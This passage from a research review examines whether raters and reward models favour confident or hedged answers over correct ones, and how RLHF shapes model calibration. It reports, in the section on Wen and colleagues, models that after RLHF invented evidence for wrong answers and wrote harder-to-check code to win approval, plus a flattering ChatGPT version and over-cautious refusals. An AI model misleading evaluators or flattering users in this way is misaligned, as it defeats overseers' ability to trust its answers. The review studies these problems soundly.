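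The crowdworkers' overall impression of an answer may also have affected how factual they thought it was. In another part of the study, they saw some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. They marked these as less factual, although they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. An authoritative tone can presumably have the opposite effect and make an answer seem more factual.

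The instructions changed what the models said as well as how they said it, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of tone. When asked for a sloe gin recipe, a model given the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% under that instruction. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. People rated cautious answers lowest for overall quality, but that may have been because the answers gave less information.

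The estimates of true errors are also rough. With 300 answers across five styles, there were about 60 per style, so each rate is probably based on 15 errors or fewer, and the people who checked the answers knew the hypothesis. Overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, but raters scored assertiveness by judging how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was. A good answer is more persuasive almost by definition, which would inflate the correlation.

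### Hedges on right and wrong answers

A more recent experiment changed the wording of an answer while keeping the answer itself the same. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle in which a person tells the AI model GPT-4.1 which pieces to place. The person can see the target pattern but not the pieces, and the model can see the pieces but not the target. An instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece" may fit two pieces, so the model can choose the wrong one without the person noticing.

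The researchers knew which piece the person had meant, so they could tell that only about 36% of the moves were right. They showed the recordings to 210 people, each of whom saw one of five versions. Participants were asked how likely each move was to be right, how confident the model sounded, and whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask the model to check, or give a clearer instruction.

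| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Apparent confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

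With the original message alone, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Adding a description helped because they could compare the piece with the instruction. Adding hedges helped further when the researchers used their knowledge of the correct answer to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. Participants accepted the hedged moves 34% of the time, compared with 59% when the same moves had only the description.

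Acceptance of right moves fell from 79% to 74%, which was not statistically significant. This suggests that hedging some moves did little harm to the model's credibility on others. It doesn't show that people forgave hedges on right answers, because no right move in this version had one.

The fourth version is closer to what a real system could do. The researchers had the model estimate the probability that each piece was the intended one, and added a hedge whenever the probabilities were spread widely across the pieces. About 69% of these hedges were on wrong moves, but 64% of all moves were wrong, so random hedging would have done almost as well.

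When a right move came with a hedge, participants' average estimate that the move was right dropped from 82 to 59 out of 100, and acceptance dropped from 87% to 49%. On wrong moves, the same kind of hedge lowered the estimate only from 62 to 52. The drop was perhaps larger for right moves because participants had trusted them more to begin with. The results for hedged right moves cover only 13 moves, and Poelitz and colleagues report them without a separate significance test.

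Hedging also led participants to accept those 13 right moves less often than the wrong moves that the model was sure about, a reversal that the paper doesn't discuss. With descriptions alone, participants accepted the right moves 87% of the time and the wrong moves 56% of the time. When the model hedged on the right moves but not the wrong ones, they accepted the right moves 49% of the time and the wrong moves 62% of the time.

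Participants weren't necessarily unreasonable. Someone who hesitates over a hedged move can ask the model to check it with little effort, whereas a preference rater has to choose between answers as they stand. The participants also couldn't know how well this model's hedges tracked its errors. Responding to hedges in the same way helped them when the hedges were accurate and hurt them when the hedges were nearly random.

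### Which claims these experiments test

The experiments address different parts of the question of whether raters reward apparent open-mindedness over correctness. No experiment involved training a model on the collected ratings, so none directly tests the claim about training.

| Experiment | What varied | Known right answer? | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues | Receptiveness | No | Ratings claim, supported |
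| Hosking and colleagues | Assertiveness and complexity, with some content | Estimated by the researchers | Ratings claim for hedging, loosely; the evidence runs against it |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Hedges | Yes | Ratings claim for hedging, contradicted; reversal in the opposite direction |
| Rathje and colleagues | Agreement with the user | No | None directly; measures perceived bias |
| Cheng and colleagues | Agreement and warmth | Only a forum's verdict | Ratings claim for agreement, supported |

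Only Poelitz and colleagues vary a display across answers known to be right or wrong while keeping the answer itself fixed. Their participants decided whether to accept moves one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show which of two answers a preference rater would choose. Testing the reversal claim for receptiveness would require comparing a blunt right answer with a receptive wrong one, and none of these experiments does that.

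If receptiveness raises ratings of models' factual answers as much as it raises ratings of their moral advice, it would add only about 0.13 points out of seven. A rater who saw that an answer was wrong would presumably deduct far more than that, so receptiveness should seldom lead raters to prefer an answer they can see is wrong. It could still determine which answer they prefer when they can't tell which is right.

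## Do reward models and trained models pick up these preferences?

Reward models learn to penalize expressed doubt, and some almost always score a confident answer above the same answer expressed with low confidence. Models trained with RLHF also tend to express more confidence than earlier versions of the same models. The main evidence that training can reward hedging instead is a remark about InstructGPT, whose developers had told raters to value humility. Nearly all of this evidence is about confidence and doubt, so it supports few conclusions about receptiveness or independence.

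### InstructGPT and the pumpkin

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, because it depended on the weight of the cannonball, the force of the impact and several other factors. It then listed possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it, whereas Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably just explode.

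They suspected that their own instructions were partly to blame. They had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", or awareness of the limits of one's knowledge. The raters may therefore have favoured answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. This suspicion comes from the people who ran the training, but they didn't test it. They would have had to train a second model on ratings collected without the instruction and compare how often the two models hedged. They wrote that the effect of different instructions on raters and models still needed study. They chose the prompt to illustrate the problem, so the example doesn't show how common over-hedging was.

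Another example from Ouyang and colleagues looks even more like misplaced open-mindedness. They asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, and it replied that there was no clear answer. The reply described what "some experts believe", added other theories, admitted that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them, and left the matter to the individual. It never mentioned that people shouldn't eat socks. Ouyang and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of training prompts with false premises, not to the humility instruction. The original GPT-3's answer, about tasting "the essence of enlightenment", was equally silly but more confident.

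### Tracing overconfidence back to the raters

*Relying on the Unreliable* found the opposite problem, overconfidence, in chatbots from 2023. The researchers put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When prompts asked for such expressions, for step-by-step reasoning, or for both, an average of 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were less accurate, at 32%, but those that expressed certainty were still right only 53% of the time. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

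To find the source of this overconfidence, the researchers compared models at different stages of training. Base models, which have learned only to continue text, expressed doubt more often than certainty. So did a model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but not yet trained with RLHF. The RLHF models expressed certainty more often than doubt. The evidence that RLHF caused the change comes mainly from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, for which the researchers had a model from each stage. Meta's LLaMA-2 chat models had been through both instruction tuning and RLHF, so comparing them with their base models can't separate the effects of the two.

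The researchers next examined a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project and four datasets used to train it. They gave the model questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's". In the datasets, they counted how often each kind of expression appeared in the texts raters had chosen and in those they had rejected.

| Wording | Average reward-model score | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
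|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 | – | – |
| Expression of certainty | 0.82 | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Expression of doubt | −1.86 | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Expressions of certainty and doubt were both more common in rejected texts, so raters apparently had no special liking for certainty. In direct comparisons, they chose plain texts 9% more often than texts expressing certainty. They chose texts expressing doubt 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts expressing certainty. The researchers conclude that people are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty.

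The reward model's penalty for doubt looks far larger than the raters'. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 5.89 between a plain statement and an expression of doubt means the plain statement should win more than 99% of comparisons. But the reward model scored only the opening words of each answer, without the name of the capital city. It may score unfinished sentences oddly, so these figures are a poor guide to how much "I think" would lower a complete answer's score.

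The dataset figures don't isolate the effect of wording either. Raters may have rejected some hedged texts for being wrong, since Sadi and colleagues found that hedged answers contain more errors. The researchers also didn't train a model on data with the bias removed, which would have tested whether raters' dislike of doubt causes the overconfidence. Their account of how the overconfidence arises is plausible, and each stage fits with the next, but the evidence for it is correlational.

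### The same answer with a different confidence score

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models gave a wide range of scores before RLHF and mostly high scores afterwards. The researchers then gave reward models complete answers.

The researchers then checked whether reward models encourage this. They used RewardBench, a public set of prompts that each come with a better answer ("chosen") and a worse one ("rejected"). They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of each answer, with a random number from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. They also added an instruction explaining what the number meant. The percentages below come from their counts for three models: a Llama-3 reward model, ArmoRM, and Tulu 2, a chat model trained with direct preference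 optimisation that can also score answers.

| Comparison | Which answer the percentage counts | ArmoRM | Llama-3 | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen against rejected, no confidence line | Rejected | 8% | 17% | 25% |
| Same chosen answer, high against low confidence | High confidence | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Same rejected answer, high against low confidence | High confidence | 87% | 94% | 59% |
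| Chosen with low confidence against rejected with high | Rejected | 59% | 52% | 36% |

A reward model can reasonably score a good answer higher for being confident, because the confidence fits the answer. But in the third row, all three models usually scored the confident version of a bad answer higher, even though high confidence makes a bad answer more misleading. This suggests that they rewarded the confidence number regardless of the answer's quality.

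The result in the last row is close to the reversal claim, but it concerns reward models, not people. ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher in only 8% of pairs without the confidence lines, but in 59% when the lines gave that answer the higher confidence. Tulu 2's rate rose less, from 25% to 36%, though the model was worse at telling the answers apart without the lines. RewardBench's chosen answers are better overall, but that doesn't always mean they are correct and the rejected ones wrong.

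The source of this bias is unclear because, as Leng and colleagues point out, preference data seldom include stated confidence levels. Reward models may have learned raters' dislike of doubt expressed in words and generalized it to numbers. Their training data may also contain so many reviews and marks out of ten that they treat a 9 at the end of a text as a good grade. If the second explanation is right, the experiment overstates how much they would reward confidence in ordinary prose.

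### Two corrections

Leng and colleagues tried two ways of removing the bias. The first retrains the reward model on high- and low-confidence versions of each answer. It should learn to score the confident version higher for a chosen answer and the unconfident version higher for a rejected one. If r is the score, the loss for each pair of answers is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

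where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the function that the Bradley–Terry formula applies to a difference in scores. After this extra training, the Llama-3 reward model scored the confident version of a rejected answer higher 38% of the time, down from 94%. For chosen answers, the figure fell from 97% to 64%, so the model also became less willing to reward confidence that was appropriate.

The second correction leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. The researchers remove the confidence line from the answer, have the reward model score what is left, and compare this score with a running average of recent ones. Then they adjust it:

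adjusted score = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

Confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 has an adjusted score of 2.8 if the model stated a confidence of 0.9, but only 1.2 if it stated 0.1. An answer that scores 0 is adjusted to −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and to 0.8 at 0.1. The language model therefore gets the most reward by stating high confidence in answers that the reward model scores above the average and low confidence in those it scores below.

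The researchers measured the results using expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by stated confidence. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, a small model, when it solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test step by step.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 54.8% | 0.437 |
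| Ordinary RLHF | 73.9% | 0.257 |
| RLHF with the retrained reward model | 77.0% | 0.191 |
| RLHF with adjusted scores | 76.4% | 0.155 |

Across two language models, six sets of questions and two styles of prompt, the retrained reward model led to a lower calibration error than ordinary RLHF in 23 of 24 comparisons, and the adjusted scores did so in all 24. Neither correction lowered scores much on two tests of general helpfulness.

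Ordinary RLHF is harder to assess. Leng and colleagues write that it made calibration worse, but their results show calibration error falling in 13 of the 24 comparisons. On the mathematics problems, the error fell because accuracy rose, not because stated confidence fell. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. By this estimate, Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence was about 98% before RLHF and almost 100% afterwards. With adjusted scores, it was still about 92%, while the model got 76% of the problems right.

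The first correction relies on which answer is labeled better in the preference data, and the second on which answers the reward model already scores highly. Neither uses the correct answers to the questions. Both should help where raters can tell good answers from bad ones, but if raters preferred a fluent wrong answer, either correction could teach a model to be confident in it.

### How the same method can cause both problems

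RLHF can make one model hedge on a question about a pumpkin and others claim near-total certainty because a reward model learns from its raters' choices, which instructions can change. Ouyang and colleagues asked their raters to reward humility. Raters without that instruction may fall back on the common preference for people who sound sure.

The mix of questions in the training comparisons also affects what a reward model learns. Suppose that hedging raises an answer's score by 0.3 on open-ended questions, where "it depends" is often reasonable, and lowers it by 0.3 on simple factual ones. A reward model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart will learn roughly the average. If 70% of the comparisons concern open-ended questions, that average is +0.12, and a model trained on the scores will hedge even on factual questions, such as the capital of a country. If only 30% do, the average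 is −0.12, and the model will sound sure even on open-ended questions, such as who will win next year's election. A better reward model would learn when each style is appropriate, but InstructGPT's had limited data to learn this from. Only about 15% of the customer prompts behind its training were question-answering tasks, while nearly half asked the model to generate text.

The uncertainty also took different forms. InstructGPT's answer attributed the uncertainty to the physics of pumpkins, while "I think it's" and "Confidence: 2" express doubt about the speaker's own answer. In Gaertig and Simmons's experiments, people disliked unsure advisers but not uncertain advice, so raters could easily reward answers like InstructGPT's and penalise ones that express self-doubt. The pumpkin answer was also long, and raters tend to like long answers for other reasons.

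Overconfidence seems to do more lasting harm to users than over-hedging. In a trivia game from *Relying on the Unreliable*, people saw an AI agent's answers and chose whether to rely on them or look up the answer themselves. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking it up. Depending on the version of the game, five of the first 20 answers were either confident but wrong or hesitant but right. In the remaining 30 rounds, the agent's confidence always matched its accuracy.

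Players who had seen the confident errors made good decisions 76% of the time in the early rounds and 86% of the time later. Those who had seen the needless doubts started lower, at 66%, but improved to 98%. The groups were small, with 25 people recruited for each version, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude people who weren't trying. Still, if the difference is real, developers who are unsure how much a model should hedge have some reason to choose too much hedging over too little.

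### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on ratings also makes answers more correct, which over-hedging and overconfidence don't show. It used two small open models from 2023, one for reading comprehension and one for programming. People judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and the researchers compared these judgments with the correct ones.

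In the reading task, the model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

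| | Reading, reward from task judgements | Reading, reward from Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. After RLHF with the first reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. They also became more confident in these mistakes.

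Approval rose without a gain in correctness, which supports part of the training claim. But the trained models won approval through behaviour closer to skilled advocacy than to open-mindedness. In the reading task, they selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and argued for them consistently. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes people usually look for.

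The three-minute time limit probably made the problem worse, because few people can carefully read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) that quickly. Most evaluators must have relied heavily on the model's argument and whatever evidence they found by skimming. In the programming task, the reward came from a program instead of a reward model trained on ratings. The program checked whether the code passed two simple tests, which the researchers chose because their evaluators tended to write similar ones.

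RLHF can improve correctness. In Leng and colleagues' experiments, ordinary RLHF raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems by 19 percentage points. InstructGPT invented information in 21% of its answers on tasks that required it to stick to a given text, compared with 41% for GPT-3, though some of that improvement may have come from imitating the contractors' answers. But Wen and colleagues show that approval can rise without any gain in correctness when evaluators have little chance of checking the answers. Their models were small even then and are now old, so the size of the effect may be very different in current models.

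### When AI models do the rating

Many developers use AI models as raters. A test of AI models as job interviewers suggests that they are often no fairer to hedged answers than people are. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) prepared hedged and confident answers to 100 interview questions for software jobs, keeping the content the same. Seven AI models then scored the answers on a five-point scale.

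Hedged answers averaged 2.61 and confident ones 3.28, so hedging lowered the score by about 20%. The abstract says 25.6%, which is roughly how much higher the confident answers scored. All seven models penalised hedging, though to different degrees. Hedging also affected what they wrote about the candidates' knowledge. Llama 70B described 7 of 11 confident candidates as having at least a basic technical understanding, compared with 2 of 11 hedging candidates, although the technical content was the same.

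An employer may reasonably want a candidate who sounds sure, so these scores might not carry over to ordinary questions. The hedged answers also expressed doubt about things the candidate had got right, which is poor calibration. A fairer test for this purpose would also include wrong answers and check whether the models still preferred the confident versions. Kharchenko and colleagues were mainly concerned with discrimination, because some research finds that women hedge more than men in interviews. The difference they cite is small: 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.3 for men.

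AI raters may share human preferences and apply them more consistently. Findeis and colleagues compared GPT-4-Turbo's ratings with four sets of human ratings of the same answers in the MultiPref dataset. All five sets favoured longer and more formal answers, but the AI model's did so most strongly. Its preference for formal language had a strength of 0.17, compared with 0.10 to 0.13 for the human ratings. Neither confidence nor admitting uncertainty was among the five traits on which the ratings differed most.

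Developers might be able to change what AI raters and reward models favour by telling them what a user wants. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EVALUESTEER* with four chat models acting as judges and two reward models. Each model read a profile of an imaginary user and had to choose the answer that user would prefer. The profile described the user's values and whether they wanted answers that were long or short, easy or hard to read, warm or cold, and high or low in confidence.

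With a full profile of about 200 statements about values and four about style, the best model chose correctly about 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, the best models were right more than 99% of the time, partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly from those statements. Even so, the gap suggests that the models had more trouble finding the relevant preference than acting on it. They followed preferences about confidence about as well as those about length or reading difficulty. A clear request for humble answers can therefore override a reward model's preference for confident ones.

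When one answer matched only the user's values and the other matched only their preferred style, the models favoured the style match by an average of 33 percentage points. Ghate and colleagues describe this as a preference for style over substance, but by substance they mean agreement with the user's values, such as the importance of family. Neither answer was correct or incorrect, so the result doesn't show that the models would choose a wrong answer because it sounded humbler than a blunt, correct one.

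The paper is also unclear about how many of the six models favour confidence when they have no profile to follow. Its results section names only GPT-4.1-Mini, but according to its discussion, five of the six lean towards longer and more confident answers.

### Released models

In April 2025, Meta released the model Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena, and users noticed that the two behaved differently. Findeis and colleagues later compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts, using the strength measure they had applied to human preferences. The measure runs from −1, if the public version shows more of a trait in every pair of answers, to 1, if the Arena version always does.

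| Trait | Arena version compared with public version |
|---|---|
| Longer | +0.97 |
| More bold and italic text | +0.96 |
| More enthusiastic | +0.95 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.03 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |
| More formal | −0.37 |

The Arena version gave longer answers in nearly every pair but admitted uncertainty slightly less often, even though longer answers have more room for such admissions. The comparison can't establish whether Meta adapted this version to please Arena users. If it did, the adaptation relied on length, formatting and enthusiasm rather than humility. That would fit the voting data, in which users strongly favoured longer and better-formatted answers and slightly penalised admissions of uncertainty.

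Findeis and colleagues also followed the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini families over about a year, up to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.3-Chat and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model the same 500 prompts and compared its answers with GPT-4o's. The families became more alike in how often they complimented the user, and they raised ethical considerations at similar rates throughout. They differed noticeably in their use of bold and italics, and ChatGPT's style changed more from one version to the next than Claude's or Gemini's.

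These trends are hard to explain by raters' tastes alone. If every developer were training only towards what people like, the families should also have become more alike in their use of formatting, since raters in both Arena and MultiPref favoured it. Companies also decide how their models should sound, and sometimes change those decisions. OpenAI, for instance, withdrew one version of ChatGPT's model after complaints that it flattered users and agreed with them too much.

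## How do preference raters differ from the general public?

Preference raters usually know less about the source of an answer than the public does, and a wrong choice has milder consequences for them. This could make them rely more on displays of open-mindedness, but some features of their work tend to have the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have asked working raters and a sample of the public to judge the same answers, so the best available evidence comes from comparisons between groups of raters. Most groups like the same things in an answer, but they differ greatly in how much they mind a refusal.

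### Four kinds of judge

The table compares typical contractors, crowdworkers and volunteers who vote on leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena with a citizen deciding whom to believe.

| | Contractors | Crowdworkers | Leaderboard voters | Citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Freelancers who passed a developer's screening | People who do short paid tasks online | Volunteers trying out chatbots | Anyone with a decision to make |
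| What they are told | Detailed written criteria | Brief instructions | To pick the better answer | Nothing, or conflicting advice |
| What they see | Several unsigned answers, usually to someone else's question | Usually two unsigned answers | Two unsigned answers to their own question | A named source, often with a title and a reputation |
| Whether they can check facts | If time allows | In principle, but it rarely pays | Yes, and they may already know the answer | Sometimes, for example by asking a second expert |
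| What an error costs them | Little, unless the developer notices | Little, unless they fail an attention check | Little, unless they act on the answer | Anything from nothing to their health |

Contractors may have more reason to worry about disagreeing with the developer than about getting a fact wrong. Ouyang and colleagues recruited InstructGPT's raters through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked model answers by quality and wrote replies to sensitive prompts. The team looked for roughly 75% agreement between the applicants' flags and rankings and its own. Applicants also said for which topics and cultural groups they could judge sensitive speech. No part of the screening specifically tested whether they could tell true answers from false ones.

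The contractors therefore partly shared the researchers' preferences about answers before they started work. If the researchers preferred humble answers, the screening would have favoured applicants who did too.

Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest national groups, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Norms about how to disagree politely vary between countries, so the mix of nationalities could affect how raters respond to receptiveness, but 19 people are too few to test this.

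### What OpenAI told its raters

OpenAI told its raters to reward humility, but its instructions for the final evaluations also warned against misplaced hedging. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." A rater who followed this rule would mark down InstructGPT's reply about eating socks after meditating, which made the same mistake. But OpenAI revised its instructions throughout the project and used this version to judge finished models, so the rankings that trained the reward model may not reflect the rule.

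Although truthfulness and harmlessness came first in those evaluations, raters could choose a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject wasn't high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a helpful customer assistant. People mostly want a customer assistant to be clear and polite, and seldom want one to challenge widely accepted views, but they have reason to look for other qualities in a doctor. The comparison could therefore make raters care more about receptiveness than the public does, and less about independence from authorities.

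How raters recorded their judgements may also matter. They scored each answer from 1 to 7, ticked a box if it contained made-up information, and then ranked all the answers to the prompt. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality but dropped tied pairs when it trained the reward model. A pair of similar answers therefore affected training only if the rater broke the tie, for example by tone. As a result, displays of open-mindedness could influence the reward model more than they influenced the raters' overall judgements.

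### Do displays matter more to raters?

Preference raters may reward apparent open-mindedness more than the general public does. The strongest reason to expect this is that raters judge unsigned answers, which lack the credentials that Johnson's survey respondents favoured most, so they have little to judge but the text and its tone.

Raters also see unsigned answers, so they can't consider the source's track record when an answer expresses uncertainty. A patient who has known her doctor for ten years can take "I am not sure" as a sign of honesty, because she has seen the doctor be right about other things. Giving a range did not harm the BBC readers' trust in familiar statisticians, but it might reduce raters' trust in an answer from an unknown source.

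Comparing answers side by side makes small differences in tone more noticeable. Answers from similar models often agree on the facts and may differ mainly in tone, length and layout.

But a side-by-side comparison also exposes factual disagreements. Someone who reads one confident article about a medieval battle has little reason to doubt the date it gives. A rater who reads 1415 in one answer and 1416 in the other knows that at least one is wrong and what to look up. Raters with enough time can therefore catch some errors that an ordinary reader would miss.

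Raters also see the same displays of open-mindedness over and over. If they shared the work equally, InstructGPT's contractors each ranked roughly 800 sets of answers, and nearly a third of those surveyed called the work repetitive. Someone who has read "I understand your concern" several hundred times may well stop giving credit for it, although boredom could equally lead a rater to skim and judge by first impressions.

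Loyalty also matters less for raters. A citizen may think a commentator is fair-minded because they vote for the same party, much as participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the chatbot that agreed with them as unbiased. A contractor judging a reply to a stranger's request for a product description has no side to take. Contractors labelled only 7.7% of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model as asking for opinions, and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgement. Disagreements like those Isley and colleagues used, where receptiveness made such a difference, were therefore rare in this work.

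Following a contrarian can also give members of the public a sense of belonging or something interesting to tell their friends. Raters get neither from preferring an anonymous answer that contradicts the experts, so independence from authorities probably matters less in ratings than on social media.

Whether displays of open-mindedness sway raters more than the public probably depends on the question. When raters can't check an answer, the lack of credentials should make these displays matter more to them than to the public. If raters can check quickly and actually do so, comparing answers side by side should make the displays matter less.

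### Experts, non-experts and an AI model

MultiPref is useful here because two experts, two non-experts and the AI model GPT-4 Turbo judged each of its 10,000 pairs of answers. Findeis and colleagues split the human judgements into two expert sets and two non-expert sets, then measured which traits each set favoured. The table shows the five traits on which the judges differed most, on the same strength scale from −1 to 1 as before.

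| Trait | Experts (two sets) | Non-experts (two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Better structured | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

The experts had the same preferences as the other judges on every trait but held them less strongly, though the difference was tiny for bold and italics. Experts chose the longer answer about 66% of the time, compared with 69% for non-experts and 70% for GPT-4 Turbo. Training in a subject seems to only slightly reduce the preference for longer answers.

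Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI models may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts do. The experts may instead have had the same tastes but known more. The invented rater described earlier gave an answer 1.0 for being correct and 0.4 for a display. Suppose exactly one answer in each pair is correct and exactly one has the display, with the two features unrelated. If the rater can't tell which answer is correct, they choose the one with the display 60% of the time. If they can always tell, they choose it 58% of the time, because correctness sometimes outweighs the display. On the strength scale, this is a drop from 0.20 to 0.16, which is proportionally about as large as the gap between non-experts and experts on length. Experts could therefore appear less swayed by style even if they liked it just as much.

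Findeis and colleagues don't give separate figures for how experts and non-experts responded to confidence or admissions of uncertainty. Human raters overall slightly favoured both. The table shows only the five largest differences between the two groups, so they can't have differed by more than about 0.06 on either trait. Experts may still have slightly liked admissions of uncertainty while non-experts slightly disliked them.

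A smaller test on 1,000 MultiPref pairs measured the preferences of experts alone. Their preference for more confident answers had a strength of 0.21, almost the same as their preference for more correct ones, at 0.20. But this test used GPT-4o-mini instead of Gemini to mark the traits. Findeis and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4o-mini's choices matched a researcher's 57% of the time for confidence and 48% for correctness. Guessing would match half the time, so the test is very weak evidence of what experts prefer.

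Ouyang and colleagues also compared the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data with a separate group who had produced none of it. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, so the model had not learned only the quirks of the people who trained it. But the difference in quality was large, with raters choosing the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time. Two groups can agree on such a clear difference and still disagree about whether a hedge makes an answer better. Ouyang and colleagues say that researchers still need to study broader groups of users.

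### Recruited raters and volunteers

The largest differences are between collections rather than within MultiPref. PRISM's participants and Arena's volunteers wrote their own prompts, but MultiPref's raters did not. The percentages below, again calculated from Findeis and colleagues' figures, show how often people chose the answer with more of the trait.

| Trait | MultiPref | PRISM | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
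| Refuses to answer | 59% | 34% | 13% |
| More avoidant tone | 49% | 41% | 17% |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | 53% | 48% | 41% |
| More polite | 71% | 63% | 51% |
| More confident | 65% | 61% | 62% |

All three groups liked confidence about equally. They differed far more on refusals. MultiPref's raters chose them slightly more often than not, while Arena's users almost always rejected them. The groups fell in the same order in how much they favored answers that admitted more uncertainty, but the gaps were much smaller.

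Part of the difference may be that Arena users need answers to their own questions, while MultiPref's raters judge answers to other people's prompts. A refusal doesn't help a user who wants to fix a spreadsheet, but a rater who doesn't need it fixed may see the refusal as careful. If so, people with a real question will react more like Arena's volunteers and be less patient with a model that avoids answering. Training on ratings of other people's prompts would then make models more cautious than their users want.

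But the prompts also differ. MultiPref draws partly on Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, where refusing can be the right reply. MultiPref raters chose the answer with less harmful information 67% of the time, while Arena users chose it 34% of the time. Some of the apparent tolerance for refusals may therefore be approval of turning down harmful requests. The collections also contain answers from different models, so the differences in the table could come from the raters, from what they rated, or from both.

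No study seems to have compared raters with the public directly by giving working contractors, crowdworkers and a representative sample of the public the same pairs of answers, including pairs in which only one answer is correct. MultiPref comes closest because its experts and non-experts saw the same pairs. But its non-experts were also recruited raters, and they compared unsigned answers, so their judgements can't show how people respond to a hedged statement from a named doctor or a newspaper they have read for years.

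### What raters believe about the model

Raters may judge the same answer differently depending on how capable they think the model is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with videos of a simulated self-driving car.

In their theory, a rater judges an action partly by what the car would probably do next, so two raters with the same goal can prefer different routes. Suppose a risky turn leads to a junction where one choice earns 10 points and the other loses 10, while the safe route earns nothing. A rater who expects the car to choose correctly 80% of the time values the turn at 6 points (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10) and should prefer it, while a rater who expects 40% values it at −2 and should prefer the safe route.

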